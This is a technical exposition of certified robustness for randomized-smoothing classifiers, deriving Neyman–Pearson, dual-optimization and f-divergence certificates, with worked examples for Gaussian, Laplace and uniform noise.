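# Certifying smoothed classifiers with f-divergences and functional optimization

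## What must a black-box smoothing certificate prove?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes how often each class comes up. One can therefore often prove that no change below a certain size will alter the returned class, and such a proof is called a certificate. In 2020, two research groups published general recipes for deriving certificates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, searched over every classifier consistent with the measurements, while Dvijotham and colleagues bounded how far an attack can move the noise distribution. Both recipes are black-box, meaning that they use the classifier only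 by querying it on noisy inputs.

### Inputs, noise and attackers

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of an attacker who puts a sticker too small for people to notice on a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to read the sign as "yield". Researchers proposed many heuristic defences against such attacks, but stronger attacks broke most of them. A failed attack proves little about a classifier's robustness, since a different attack may succeed.

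A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change in a stated set, called the threat model. This set usually contains all changes δ whose norm is at most r. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one entry. ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries changed. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

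Smoothing starts with a base classifier and adds random noise to its input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often under the noise, and the smoothing distribution is the distribution of the noisy input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a hummingbird, 224 pixels on a side, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 added to every colour value. The picture turns grainy, but the bird is still easy to recognise. The same noise hides the bird in a 56-pixel version. In the larger picture the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194 (σ times the square root of 150,528 colour values), whereas the attacks that smoothing can rule out at this noise level have a length of less than 2.

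Let ν be the smoothing distribution around the clean input x, and ν′ the one around an attacked input x′. Suppose the base classifier returns the top class with probability at least p when its input comes from ν. A certificate must give a lower bound on the probability of that class under every ν′ the threat model allows. If the bound is always above 1/2, no other class can win the vote, so no allowed attack can change the prediction. The certified radius is the largest attack size for which the certificate guarantees this.

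The certificate does not use the base classifier's architecture or weights. This was smoothing's practical appeal in 2019, when, as Cohen and colleagues noted, exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, while smoothing already ran on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. However, without this information, the bound must hold for the worst base classifier that fits the measurement, however strange.

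### Bounding p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and guess that the most frequent class is the top class. They then draw a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and count the number of times, k, that this class appears. The batches have to be separate because a class picked for its high count in one batch would tend to have an inflated count in that batch.

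A Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion, turns the count into a lower bound on p. The bound is the value of p at which n independent trials would produce k or more hits with probability exactly α, the accepted failure rate. With α = 0.001 and 90,300 hits in 100,000 trials, the bound is about 0.900. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains and certifies nothing. Otherwise, the bound replaces p in the formula for the radius.

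The resulting certificate holds with confidence 1 − α, here 99.9%. Because the noise draws are random, a run has at most a one in a thousand chance of certifying a radius that is too large. If the bound on p is valid, the certificate covers every attack within the radius with certainty. However, it applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which averages over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system takes a vote over finitely many copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attack just inside the radius could lower the top class's probability to barely more than half and so force frequent abstentions.

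Certifying one ImageNet image took about 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, while a plain prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

### The worst classifier for one attack

Among all base classifiers that give the top class probability p under ν, the worst case for a fixed attacked distribution ν′ is the one that gives that class the least probability under ν′. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart, identifies this classifier. The worst classifier takes the possible noisy inputs in increasing order of the likelihood ratio ν′/ν and assigns them to the top class until their total probability under ν reaches p. Inputs early in this order add the least probability under ν′ for each unit of probability under ν.

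A made-up case with four possible noisy inputs shows the mechanics.

| Noisy input | ν | ν′ | ν′/ν | Share labelled with the top class when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | all |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | all |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | half |
| d | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | none |

Inputs a and b account for 0.7 of the required 0.8. The remaining 0.1 is half of c's probability under ν, so the worst classifier labels c with the top class half the time. Under ν′ the top class then has probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45, and certification fails. If p had been measured as 0.9, the worst classifier would always have labeled c with the top class, the total under ν′ would have been 0.6, and certification would have succeeded.

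To see that no classifier does worse than the filling rule's, let t be the ratio at which the rule stops. Any other classifier with the same p moves some amount m of ν-probability from inputs with ratio at most t to inputs with ratio at least t. This removes at most tm of probability under ν′ and adds at least tm, so the total under ν′ cannot fall. The minimum also rises with p, so a lower bound on p is enough. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) states the rule as a greedy algorithm over regions of constant likelihood ratio. Given each region's probability under ν and ν′, the algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of regions.

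This minimum, taken over all allowed ν′, is the Neyman–Pearson bound. It is black-box tight because the worst classifier matches the measurement exactly, so improving the bound requires more information about the base classifier.

### The Gaussian radius

For Gaussian noise the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let ν be Gaussian around x with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let ν′ be the same distribution around x + δ. The likelihood ratio at a noisy input z is

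ν′(z)/ν(z) = exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the attack. The only part that varies with z is δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Ordering inputs by likelihood ratio therefore means ordering them along that direction, and the worst classifier is a flat cut: it gives the top class to everything on the near side of a plane at right angles to δ.

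The position of the plane follows from p. Under ν, the quantity δᵀ(z − x)/(σ‖δ‖) has a standard normal distribution. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of that distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The near side holds probability p when the plane sits at Φ⁻¹(p). Under ν′ the same quantity is still normal with unit variance, but its mean has moved to ‖δ‖/σ. So the top class keeps probability

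Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The bound depends on δ only through its ℓ2 length, and it decreases as that length grows. For all attacks of length at most r, the bound is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which exceeds 1/2 exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). This threshold, σΦ⁻¹(p), is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues when p is the only measurement.

With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282. After an attack of length 1, the top class still has probability at least Φ(0.282) = 0.611. At length 1.5, the lower bound is 0.414, which is below 1/2 and so doesn't certify the prediction. For the hummingbird at σ = 0.5, the same p would give a radius of 0.641.

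With more than two classes one can also use an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up. The worst classifier now puts the top class at the low end of the attack direction and the runner-up at the high end, and the prediction is safe while Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is larger than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Solving for r gives

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

If p = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius grows from 1.282 to 1.463. Setting p_B = 1 − p recovers the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues did this in practice because they had found that most of the remaining probability usually went to a single runner-up class.

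PixelDP, the predecessor of this result, gave the first certificates for ImageNet-sized networks. Lecuyer and colleagues obtained them using differential privacy, which limits how much a small change to a database can change the distribution of a random computation's output. The method is sound but loose. For σ = 1 and p = 0.9, its formula, as Cohen and colleagues rederive it, gives a radius of about 0.39, less than a third of the exact value. An intermediate bound by Li and colleagues, based on Rényi divergence, was also loose.

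The certificate is exact only relative to what has been measured, and an actual smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same at every input, although the certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily small. But for a linear base classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Neural networks fall between these two cases. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they changed its prediction for 17% of the images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius.

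The radius is proportional to σ, but p falls as the noise grows, so adding noise does not always enlarge the certificate. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of the test pictures, and right with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. At σ = 1, its accuracy was 44%, though it could still certify 12% of the pictures at radius 3. An ordinary network tends to misclassify heavily noisy pictures because it was not trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer and colleagues before them, trained the base classifier on noisy pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats both the privacy argument and the Gaussian theorem as standard material and describes the same trade-off, in which too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class.

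The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, which is why certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was exactly zero at that noise level.

### Other noise, other attacks

Gaussian noise made the derivation easy because the likelihood ratio depends on z through a single number and all attacks of equal ℓ2 length are equally bad. The formula also covers other threat models, but its guarantees there can be weak. An ℓ∞ attack of size r on an input with d entries can have ℓ2 length r√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. For a 32 by 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 entries, the ℓ2 radius of 1.282 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.023. Such poor results were one reason to try other noise.

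Each noise distribution needs its own derivation. Lee and colleagues give one for noise that is uniform between −γ and γ in each coordinate. The distributions ν and ν′ are then flat on two overlapping cubes, so the likelihood ratio is 0 where only the clean cube reaches, 1 on the overlap, and infinity where only the attacked cube reaches. The worst classifier assigns the top class to the region with ratio 0 first, and uses the overlap only if that region's probability under ν, m, is less than p. The top class then has probability p − m under ν′, or 0 if m is larger than p.

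We must still find the attack that makes m largest, which depends on the threat model. The worst ℓ1 attack puts the whole perturbation on one coordinate, which gives a certified radius of γ(2p − 1), or 0.8 for γ = 1 and p = 0.9. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves every coordinate by the full amount, which gives a radius of 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)), or about 0.0003 for the picture with 3,072 entries and the same γ and p. Neither formula uses any part of the Gaussian calculation.

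Uniform noise is an easy case. For attacks that alter a limited number of entries (ℓ0 attacks), Lee and colleagues use discrete noise that keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random different value. They have to group the noisy inputs by how many entries differ from the clean input and how many differ from the attacked one, then derive a combinatorial formula to count the inputs in each group. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) explains that outside the Gaussian case, the set of inputs below a given likelihood ratio can have a shape that is hard to handle, and that each new pairing of noise and norm had taken substantial effort. Solving the problem for only one attack direction gives an upper bound on the true radius, unless symmetry shows that no other direction is worse.

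Rose and Oprea made the same complaint in October 2026, in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They study attackers who tamper with both the training data and the test input, and they treat the whole training set as the input to be smoothed. Their noise draws a random subsample of the training set, perturbs the features and labels of the examples drawn, and perturbs the test input too. They write that under the Neyman–Pearson approach, any change to the noise or the threat model would require a laborious new derivation by hand. For most kinds of noise, the derivation is also intractable. Drawing k examples with replacement from a training set of n makes ν a mixture of nᵏ distributions, so for 100 draws from 1,000 examples, both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio are sums of 10³⁰⁰ terms.

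## How does a search over all base classifiers give a bound?

The Neyman–Pearson rule finds the worst classifier by sorting every noisy input by its likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues reach the same worst case without sorting, by writing certification as a minimisation over functions and then turning it into a search over a single number. The main task for each noise distribution is then to evaluate one integral.

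### The constrained problem

Let f(z) be the score, between 0 and 1, that a classifier gives the top class on a noisy input z. A classifier that outputs only labels has scores of exactly 0 or 1. Write E_ν[f] for the average score under the clean noise ν, and E_ν′[f] for the average under the attacked noise ν′. The problem that Zhang and colleagues pose is to

minimise E_ν′[f] over all f in 𝓕 and all allowed shifts δ, subject to E_ν[f] = p.

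Here ν′ is ν moved by δ, and 𝓕 is any set of functions known to contain the real base classifier. They take 𝓕 to be all functions with values between 0 and 1, which excludes no classifier.

The bound is sound because the search includes the real base classifier, which belongs to 𝓕 and has clean average p. The minimum therefore cannot exceed the real classifier's attacked average, whatever shift the attacker picks. If the minimum is above 1/2, the prediction is safe.

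The choice of 𝓕 determines how loose the bound is. If 𝓕 contained only the real classifier, the minimum would be exact, but computing it would mean finding the worst possible attack on a neural network, which is the problem smoothing was meant to avoid. Adding constraints that remove functions from 𝓕 can raise the minimum but never lower it. Zhang and colleagues leave such constraints to future work.

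The constraint can also be written as E_ν[f] ≥ p. Since the worst-case value rises with p, the extra candidates this allows never lower the minimum, and a lower confidence bound on p is again enough.

### From functions to one number

Fix one shift for the moment. Choose a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and define

L(f, λ) = E_ν′[f] + λ(p − E_ν[f]).

For any candidate with clean average at least p, the added term is zero or negative, so L is at most the attacked average. The minimum of L over all of 𝓕 is therefore no larger than the minimum attacked average among these candidates, since dropping the constraint only adds functions to the search. Every λ thus gives a valid lower bound, and maximising over λ gives the best one.

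The original problem can be written as a minimum over f of the maximum of L over λ. If f violates the constraint, the added term is positive and raising λ makes L arbitrarily large, so the outer minimum excludes such functions. The argument above swaps the minimum and the maximum. A maximum of minima never exceeds the corresponding minimum of maxima, so the swapped problem still gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

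The exchange helps because the inner problem now splits up input by input. Writing the averages as integrals gives

L(f, λ) = λp − ∫ f(z) (λν(z) − ν′(z)) dz.

With no constraint linking different inputs, f(z) can take any value between 0 and 1 at each z separately. The smallest L comes from setting f(z) = 1 wherever λν(z) is larger than ν′(z), and f(z) = 0 wherever it is smaller. The integral then collects only the positive parts of λν − ν′. Write (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0. Since the attacker may use any allowed shift, the bound must subtract the largest such integral:

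max over λ ≥ 0 of { λp − sup over δ of ∫ (λν(z) − ν′(z))₊ dz }.

The minimising function assigns the top class to inputs where ν′/ν is below λ. This is again the Neyman–Pearson worst-case classifier, and the best λ is the likelihood ratio at which the filling rule stops.

Zhang and colleagues call the integral a discrepancy between λν and ν′. If the attack does nothing, ν′ equals ν, the discrepancy is (λ − 1)₊, and the best choice, λ = 1, gives the bound p. If the attack moves all the noise to where ν has zero probability, the discrepancy is λ, the expression becomes −λ(1 − p), and the best bound is 0.

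The discrepancy is closely related to the hockey-stick divergence of order λ, which is the largest value of ν′(A) − λν(A) over all events A and equals ∫(ν′ − λν)₊. A reversal rule that Rose and Oprea state for these divergences implies that the discrepancy is the hockey-stick divergence plus λ − 1. If H(λ) is the largest hockey-stick divergence over the allowed shifts, the bound becomes

max over λ ≥ 0 of { 1 − λ(1 − p) − H(λ) }.

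This version follows from the definition of H, which implies that an event of probability q under ν has probability at most λq + H(λ) under ν′. Under ν, the other classes together have probability 1 − p. After the attack, they therefore have probability at most λ(1 − p) + H(λ), and the top class has at least 1 − λ(1 − p) − H(λ).

Zhang and colleagues collect these results in a theorem with three parts:

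1. For a general class 𝓕, the constrained minimum is at least the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of λp minus the worst discrepancy. The discrepancy is here the largest value of λE_ν[f] − E_ν′[f] that any f in 𝓕 attains. (The theorem assumes that 𝓕 and the set of shifts are compact, a technical condition.)
2. When 𝓕 contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is ∫(λν − ν′)₊. It lies between 0 and λ, and at λ = 1 it is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that ν and ν′ give to any one event.
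3. For the same class, the bound equals the constrained minimum if a single shift δ* gives the largest discrepancy at every λ ≥ 0.

### Three outcomes by hand

Suppose there are only three possible noisy inputs, a, b and c, with ν = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ν′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the measured p is 0.9. The likelihood ratios ν′/ν are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The filling rule assigns the top class all of a and b, which have a total clean probability of 0.8, and then half of c to reach 0.9. Under the attack, the top class has probability 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75.

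The dual calculation gives the bound without any filling. At λ = 2.5, the three terms of the discrepancy are 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05 for a, 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for b, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for c. They add up to 1.5, so the bound is 2.5 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.75.

| λ | λp | Discrepancy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
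| 3 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

The bound in each row holds for every classifier with p = 0.9. Any λ strictly between 0.75 and 5 gives a bound above 1/2, so a rough guess at λ would be enough to certify this prediction. The row λ = 1 gives the simplest certificate, that the attack can lower the top class's probability by at most the total variation distance, which is 0.3 here.

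At λ = 2.5, λν and ν′ are equal on c, so any score there gives the same L and the inner problem does not determine which one to use. The score must be one half to bring the clean average to the measured p = 0.9. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot have this average on these three outcomes. With continuous noise, such a classifier can match the measured average by labelling part of a region of equal likelihood ratio 1 and the rest 0.

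The example also shows that a smaller class 𝓕 can give a higher bound. Suppose we knew that the base classifier's score on c was never below 0.8. The worst remaining function scores 1 on a and 0.8 on both b and c. Its clean average is still 0.9, but its attacked average is 0.84, so the bound rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

### One attack must be worst at every λ

The theorem's equality condition is easiest to see on a plot. For a fixed attack, plot each function f with its clean average on the horizontal axis and its attacked average on the vertical axis. Averaging two functions gives another function with values between 0 and 1, so the plotted points fill a convex region. The region's lower edge is the exact worst case for each p. In the three-outcome example, the edge runs through (0, 0), (0.5, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (1, 1), and its slopes are the likelihood ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

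Choosing λ amounts to pushing a line of slope λ up against the region from below. The line's height at p is λp minus the discrepancy. A convex region has a supporting line at every point of its edge, so the best line touches the edge at p, and the dual bound is always exact for a single attack. The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses the same fact about convex regions, in the form of the separating hyperplane theorem.

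With several attacks there are several regions, and the line must lie below all of them. The union of these regions need not be convex. If their lower edges cross, the combined edge can have a section that no such line can touch.

A made-up example shows how using one λ for every attack weakens the bound. Let ν = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and p = 0.8, and let the attacker choose between A, which produces (0.35, 0.4, 0.25), and B, which produces (0.2, 0.8, 0). Filling gives an attacked probability of 0.55 under A and 0.6 under B, so the exact worst case is 0.55 and the prediction is safe. These values are reached at λ = 1 for A and λ = 2 for B, but the bound against B is 0.4 at λ = 1, and the bound against A is 0.35 at λ = 2. The best shared value is λ = 1.375, where both bounds equal 0.475, and certification fails because this is below 0.5.

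The figure 0.475 is the average result of using attack A half the time against a classifier with clean average 1, and attack B the other half against a classifier with clean average 0.6. These clean averages have the required mean of 0.8, but no attacker can do this, because the real base classifier stays the same whichever attack is chosen. Optimising λ for each attack separately and taking the lowest result can close the gap, but this requires solving a new problem for every attack.

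For many standard pairings of noise and threat model, one attack is always the worst. Rose and Oprea show this for Gaussian and uniform noise under every ℓp norm, for noise that randomly replaces entries under ℓ0, and for Laplace noise under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−‖z‖₁/b) for a scale b, needs special treatment under ℓ2.

If an attacker puts the whole length b of an ℓ2 attack on one entry, the discrepancy is 0.393 at λ = 1 and 2.00 at λ = 3. If the attacker spreads the same length evenly over very many entries, the discrepancy approaches 0.383 at λ = 1 and 2.11 at λ = 3. The concentrated attack is worse at λ = 1 and the spread-out attack is worse at λ = 3, so neither can serve as δ*.

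### The Laplace and Gaussian radii again

Zhang and colleagues test the method by deriving two known radii from it. The first is for Laplace noise against ℓ1 attacks of size at most r. Teng, Lee and Yuan had obtained this radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The worst ℓ1 attack changes only one entry, by its full size r, so the other entries cancel in the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of the ratio at z is (|z₁| − |z₁ − r|)/b, where z₁ is the noise in that entry. The ratio lies between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b), so there are three ranges of λ to check.

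- If λ is at least e^(r/b), then λν is at least ν′ everywhere, the discrepancy is λ − 1, and the bound is 1 − λ(1 − p). This falls as λ grows, so the best choice is λ = e^(r/b), with value 1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p).
- If λ is at most e^(−r/b), the discrepancy is 0 and the bound is λp, which is largest at the upper end of the range.
- In between, the discrepancy simplifies to λ − √λ e^(−r/(2b)). The bound is then √λ e^(−r/(2b)) − λ(1 − p), a quadratic in √λ with maximum e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p)).

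The maximum in the middle range applies when p is below 1 − e^(−r/b)/2, and its value is then below 1/2. When p is at or above that threshold, the best λ is e^(r/b), and the bound is at least 1/2. The two formulas meet at exactly 1/2, so the certified radius is the r at which 1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p) equals 1/2:

r = −b log(2(1 − p)).

With b = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 1.609. The lower bound on the top class's probability is 0.728 at r = 1 and 0.338 at r = 2. An attack of size r can multiply the probability of any event by at most e^(r/b). The other classes start with a total probability of 1 − p, so their total stays below one half as long as e^(r/b)(1 − p) < 1/2, which holds for every r below the radius.

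For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an ℓ2 attack of length r, the region where λν exceeds ν′ is a half-space, as in the Neyman–Pearson derivation. Its discrepancy is

λΦ( r/(2σ) + σ log λ / r ) − Φ( −r/(2σ) + σ log λ / r ).

This expression grows with r at every λ and does not depend on the attack's direction, so any attack of the maximum length can serve as δ*. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero makes the first Φ equal to p. The term λp then cancels, leaving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which gives the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 1, r = 1 and p = 0.9, the best λ is 2.185 and the bound is 0.611, the same as before.

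The same pointwise argument, with the signs reversed, also bounds the runner-up class. If that class has clean probability at most p_B, its attacked probability is at most λp_B + ∫(ν′ − λν)₊ for every λ ≥ 0. The method maximises the top class's lower bound over one multiplier, minimises the runner-up's upper bound over another, and certifies the prediction if the first result is larger for every allowed shift. For Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues recover the two-class radius of Cohen and colleagues this way. They left the runner-up bound out of their experiments to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

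### Computing the bound without a formula

For most noise, the discrepancy has no closed form. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by drawing noisy inputs from ν, computing the likelihood ratio ν′/ν at each, and averaging (λ − ν′/ν)₊ over the samples. This works because the expected value of (λ − ν′/ν)₊ under ν is ∫(λν − ν′)₊. The noise density need only be known up to a constant factor, since ν′ is a shifted copy of ν and the constant cancels in the ratio.

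Each term in the average lies between 0 and λ, so with n samples the estimate is within λ√(log(2/η)/(2n)) of the true discrepancy with probability at least 1 − η. For λ = 2.5, n = 100,000 and η = 0.001, this margin is about 0.015, and the certificate must subtract it. The final bound fails only if this estimate or the confidence bound on p fails, so its failure probability is at most the sum of theirs.

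Zhang and colleagues choose λ by trying a grid of values with small samples and keeping the most promising one. They then draw fresh samples and compute the final bound for that λ alone. The fresh samples serve the same purpose as the separate batch used to bound p.

An imperfect λ only loosens the bound, but a mistake about the worst shift can produce a false certificate. Each new pairing of noise and threat model therefore still needs a proof that identifies the worst shift. The method also still needs the likelihood ratio at every sampled input, so for the subsampled training sets that Rose and Oprea study, the dual is just as hard to evaluate directly as the filling rule.

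### Reading the bound as accuracy and robustness

In the expression λp − sup over δ of ∫(λν − ν′)₊, only the first term depends on the base classifier. Zhang and colleagues call this term accuracy and the second, with its minus sign, robustness, and describe maximising over λ as a search for the best balance between them. The split suggests two aims in designing noise. Concentrating the noise near the original input should keep p high, because the base classifier then receives inputs close to the clean one, while long tails should keep the discrepancy low, because shifting the noise then changes its density less in relative terms.

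This is a useful guide for design, but it proves less than the names suggest. The first term measures accuracy only if the top class is correct, and then only on a single input. A smoothed classifier that confidently gives the wrong label scores just as well. The formula also can't be used to predict how p will respond to a change of noise. That has to be measured, because it depends on the network and the noise used in training.

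The robustness term at a fixed λ cannot rank noise distributions either. Suppose attacks A and B from the example above are the worst attacks on two different kinds of noise, both with p = 0.8. At λ = 1 the discrepancy is 0.25 for A and 0.4 for B, so A's noise looks more robust. But with the best λ for each, the guarantee is 0.55 for A's noise and 0.6 for B's. Comparing two kinds of noise requires the whole curve of discrepancies over λ for each, together with the p that each achieves on the real classifier.

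## How do f-divergences give a bound?

The dual search of Zhang and colleagues needs the likelihood ratio ν′/ν at every sampled input and a proof of which shift is worst, both of which are hard to get for complicated noise. In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) propose a different method that aims to cover arbitrary smoothing distributions. They use one number to measure how far each attack moves the noise, and then find the worst case over every distribution within that distance of ν. An upper bound on the distance is enough, so one need not know which attack is worst.

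### Measuring how far an attack moves the noise

Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the likelihood ratio, and average the result under the clean noise:

D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[ f(ν′/ν) ].

This is the f-divergence with generator f. If the attack does nothing, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Otherwise the ratio varies around an average of 1. Since f is convex, Jensen's inequality says its average is at least f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative.

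The choice of f determines which changes in the ratio affect the divergence most. The table lists five common generators and the divergence each one gives for the earlier three-outcome example, where ν = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ν′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | 0.300 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | u log u | 0.275 |
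| χ² | (u − 1)² | 0.630 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√u − 1)² | 0.068 |
| Hockey-stick of order β | (u − β)₊ − (1 − β)₊ | 0.100 at β = 2 |

These values are not comparable across rows, because doubling a generator doubles the divergence without changing what it measures. In the last row, the term (1 − β)₊ is subtracted only to make f(1) = 0, and it is zero when β ≥ 1.

Rényi divergence is not itself an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of one. For an order α other than 1, the generator (u^α − 1)/(α − 1) gives the Hellinger divergence of order α. If its value is D, the Rényi divergence is

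(1/(α − 1)) · log(1 + (α − 1)D) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_ν[(ν′/ν)^α].

A bound on either quantity therefore gives a bound on the other. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL, and at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²). Because of the logarithm, Rényi divergences add over independent components. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, shifting pixel i by δᵢ contributes αδᵢ²/(2σ²). An attack of ℓ2 length r therefore has total divergence αr²/(2σ²), regardless of the number of pixels.

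Noise whose density drops to zero at an edge, such as uniform noise, limits which f-divergences can be used. An attack moves some of the probability to where ν has none, so the likelihood ratio is infinite there. The KL and χ² divergences are then infinite and give no certificate, while total variation, squared Hellinger and hockey-stick divergences stay finite.

### Replacing the attacks by a ball

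Let τ be an upper bound on the divergence from ν of every attacked distribution in the threat model. In the relaxed problem, the attacker can use any distribution whose divergence from ν is at most τ. This set, often called a divergence ball, contains every attacked distribution in the threat model, so a certificate for the ball also holds for the threat model.

The drawback is that the ball also contains distributions that no attacker can produce. Consider one-dimensional Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and shifts of size at most 1. A shift of r has KL divergence r²/2, so setting τ = 0.5 makes the KL ball contain every allowed shift. But this ball also contains the unshifted Gaussian with its standard deviation stretched to 1.77. A certificate based on the ball must also hold for this stretched noise.

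Mixtures of allowed attacks also lie in the ball, but including them doesn't lower the bound. The top class's probability under a mixture is an average of its probabilities under the separate attacks, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

One can shrink the set by bounding several divergences at once and keeping only the distributions that satisfy every bound.

### From a distribution to three numbers

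A distribution over noisy photographs is still far too large an object to search over. But certification only requires the probability of the top class, that of the runner-up, and that of everything else. Under the clean noise these are

θ = (p, p_B, 1 − p − p_B),

where p_B is again an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. Write ζ = (ζ_a, ζ_b, ζ_c) for the same three probabilities under attack.

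Merging outcomes never increases an f-divergence. Consider all the noisy inputs that the base classifier assigns to the top class. Their combined likelihood ratio, ζ_a/p, is the average of ν′/ν over the group, weighted by ν. By Jensen's inequality, f at that average is at most the average of f over the group. The same holds for the other two groups, and adding up all three gives

D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ D_f(ν′‖ν) ≤ τ.

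This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any processing of the outcomes, random or not. It turns the search over the ball into a problem with three unknowns:

minimise ζ_a − ζ_b over non-negative ζ with ζ_a + ζ_b + ζ_c = 1, subject to D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ.

If the minimum is positive, the top class stays ahead of the runner-up under every distribution in the ball. The objective is linear and the constraint is convex, so standard solvers handle the problem easily. The problem's size does not depend on the number of pixels. Each additional divergence adds one constraint of the same form.

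Dvijotham and colleagues prove that this program gives the exact worst case over the ball when only p and p_B are known about the classifier. The bound above shows one direction. For the other, we take any ζ that satisfies the constraint and multiply ν by ζ_a/p on the top-class inputs, by ζ_b/p_B on the runner-up's inputs, and by the corresponding factor on the rest. The resulting distribution's likelihood ratio to ν is constant within each group, so its divergence from ν is exactly D_f(ζ‖θ), which places it in the ball. Reducing the problem to three numbers therefore doesn't loosen the bound, and any looseness comes from the ball.

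The result is an information-limited certificate, since it uses only the top two probabilities. The same paper has a full-information version, which uses the distribution of the base classifier's scores.

### The solution for KL divergence

To change the prediction, an attack must at least bring ζ_a down to ζ_b. Certification therefore comes down to finding the smallest divergence at which the two can be equal. For KL, a short identity gives the answer. Define

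Z = 2√(p·p_B) + 1 − p − p_B = 1 − (√p − √p_B)²,

and let ζ* be the triple (√(p·p_B), √(p·p_B), 1 − p − p_B) divided by Z. For any ζ with ζ_a = ζ_b, expanding the logarithms gives

KL(ζ‖θ) = KL(ζ‖ζ*) − log Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero at ζ = ζ*. Making the two classes equal therefore takes a divergence of at least −log Z, and pushing the runner-up ahead takes more. The prediction is safe whenever

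τ < −log( 1 − (√p − √p_B)² ).

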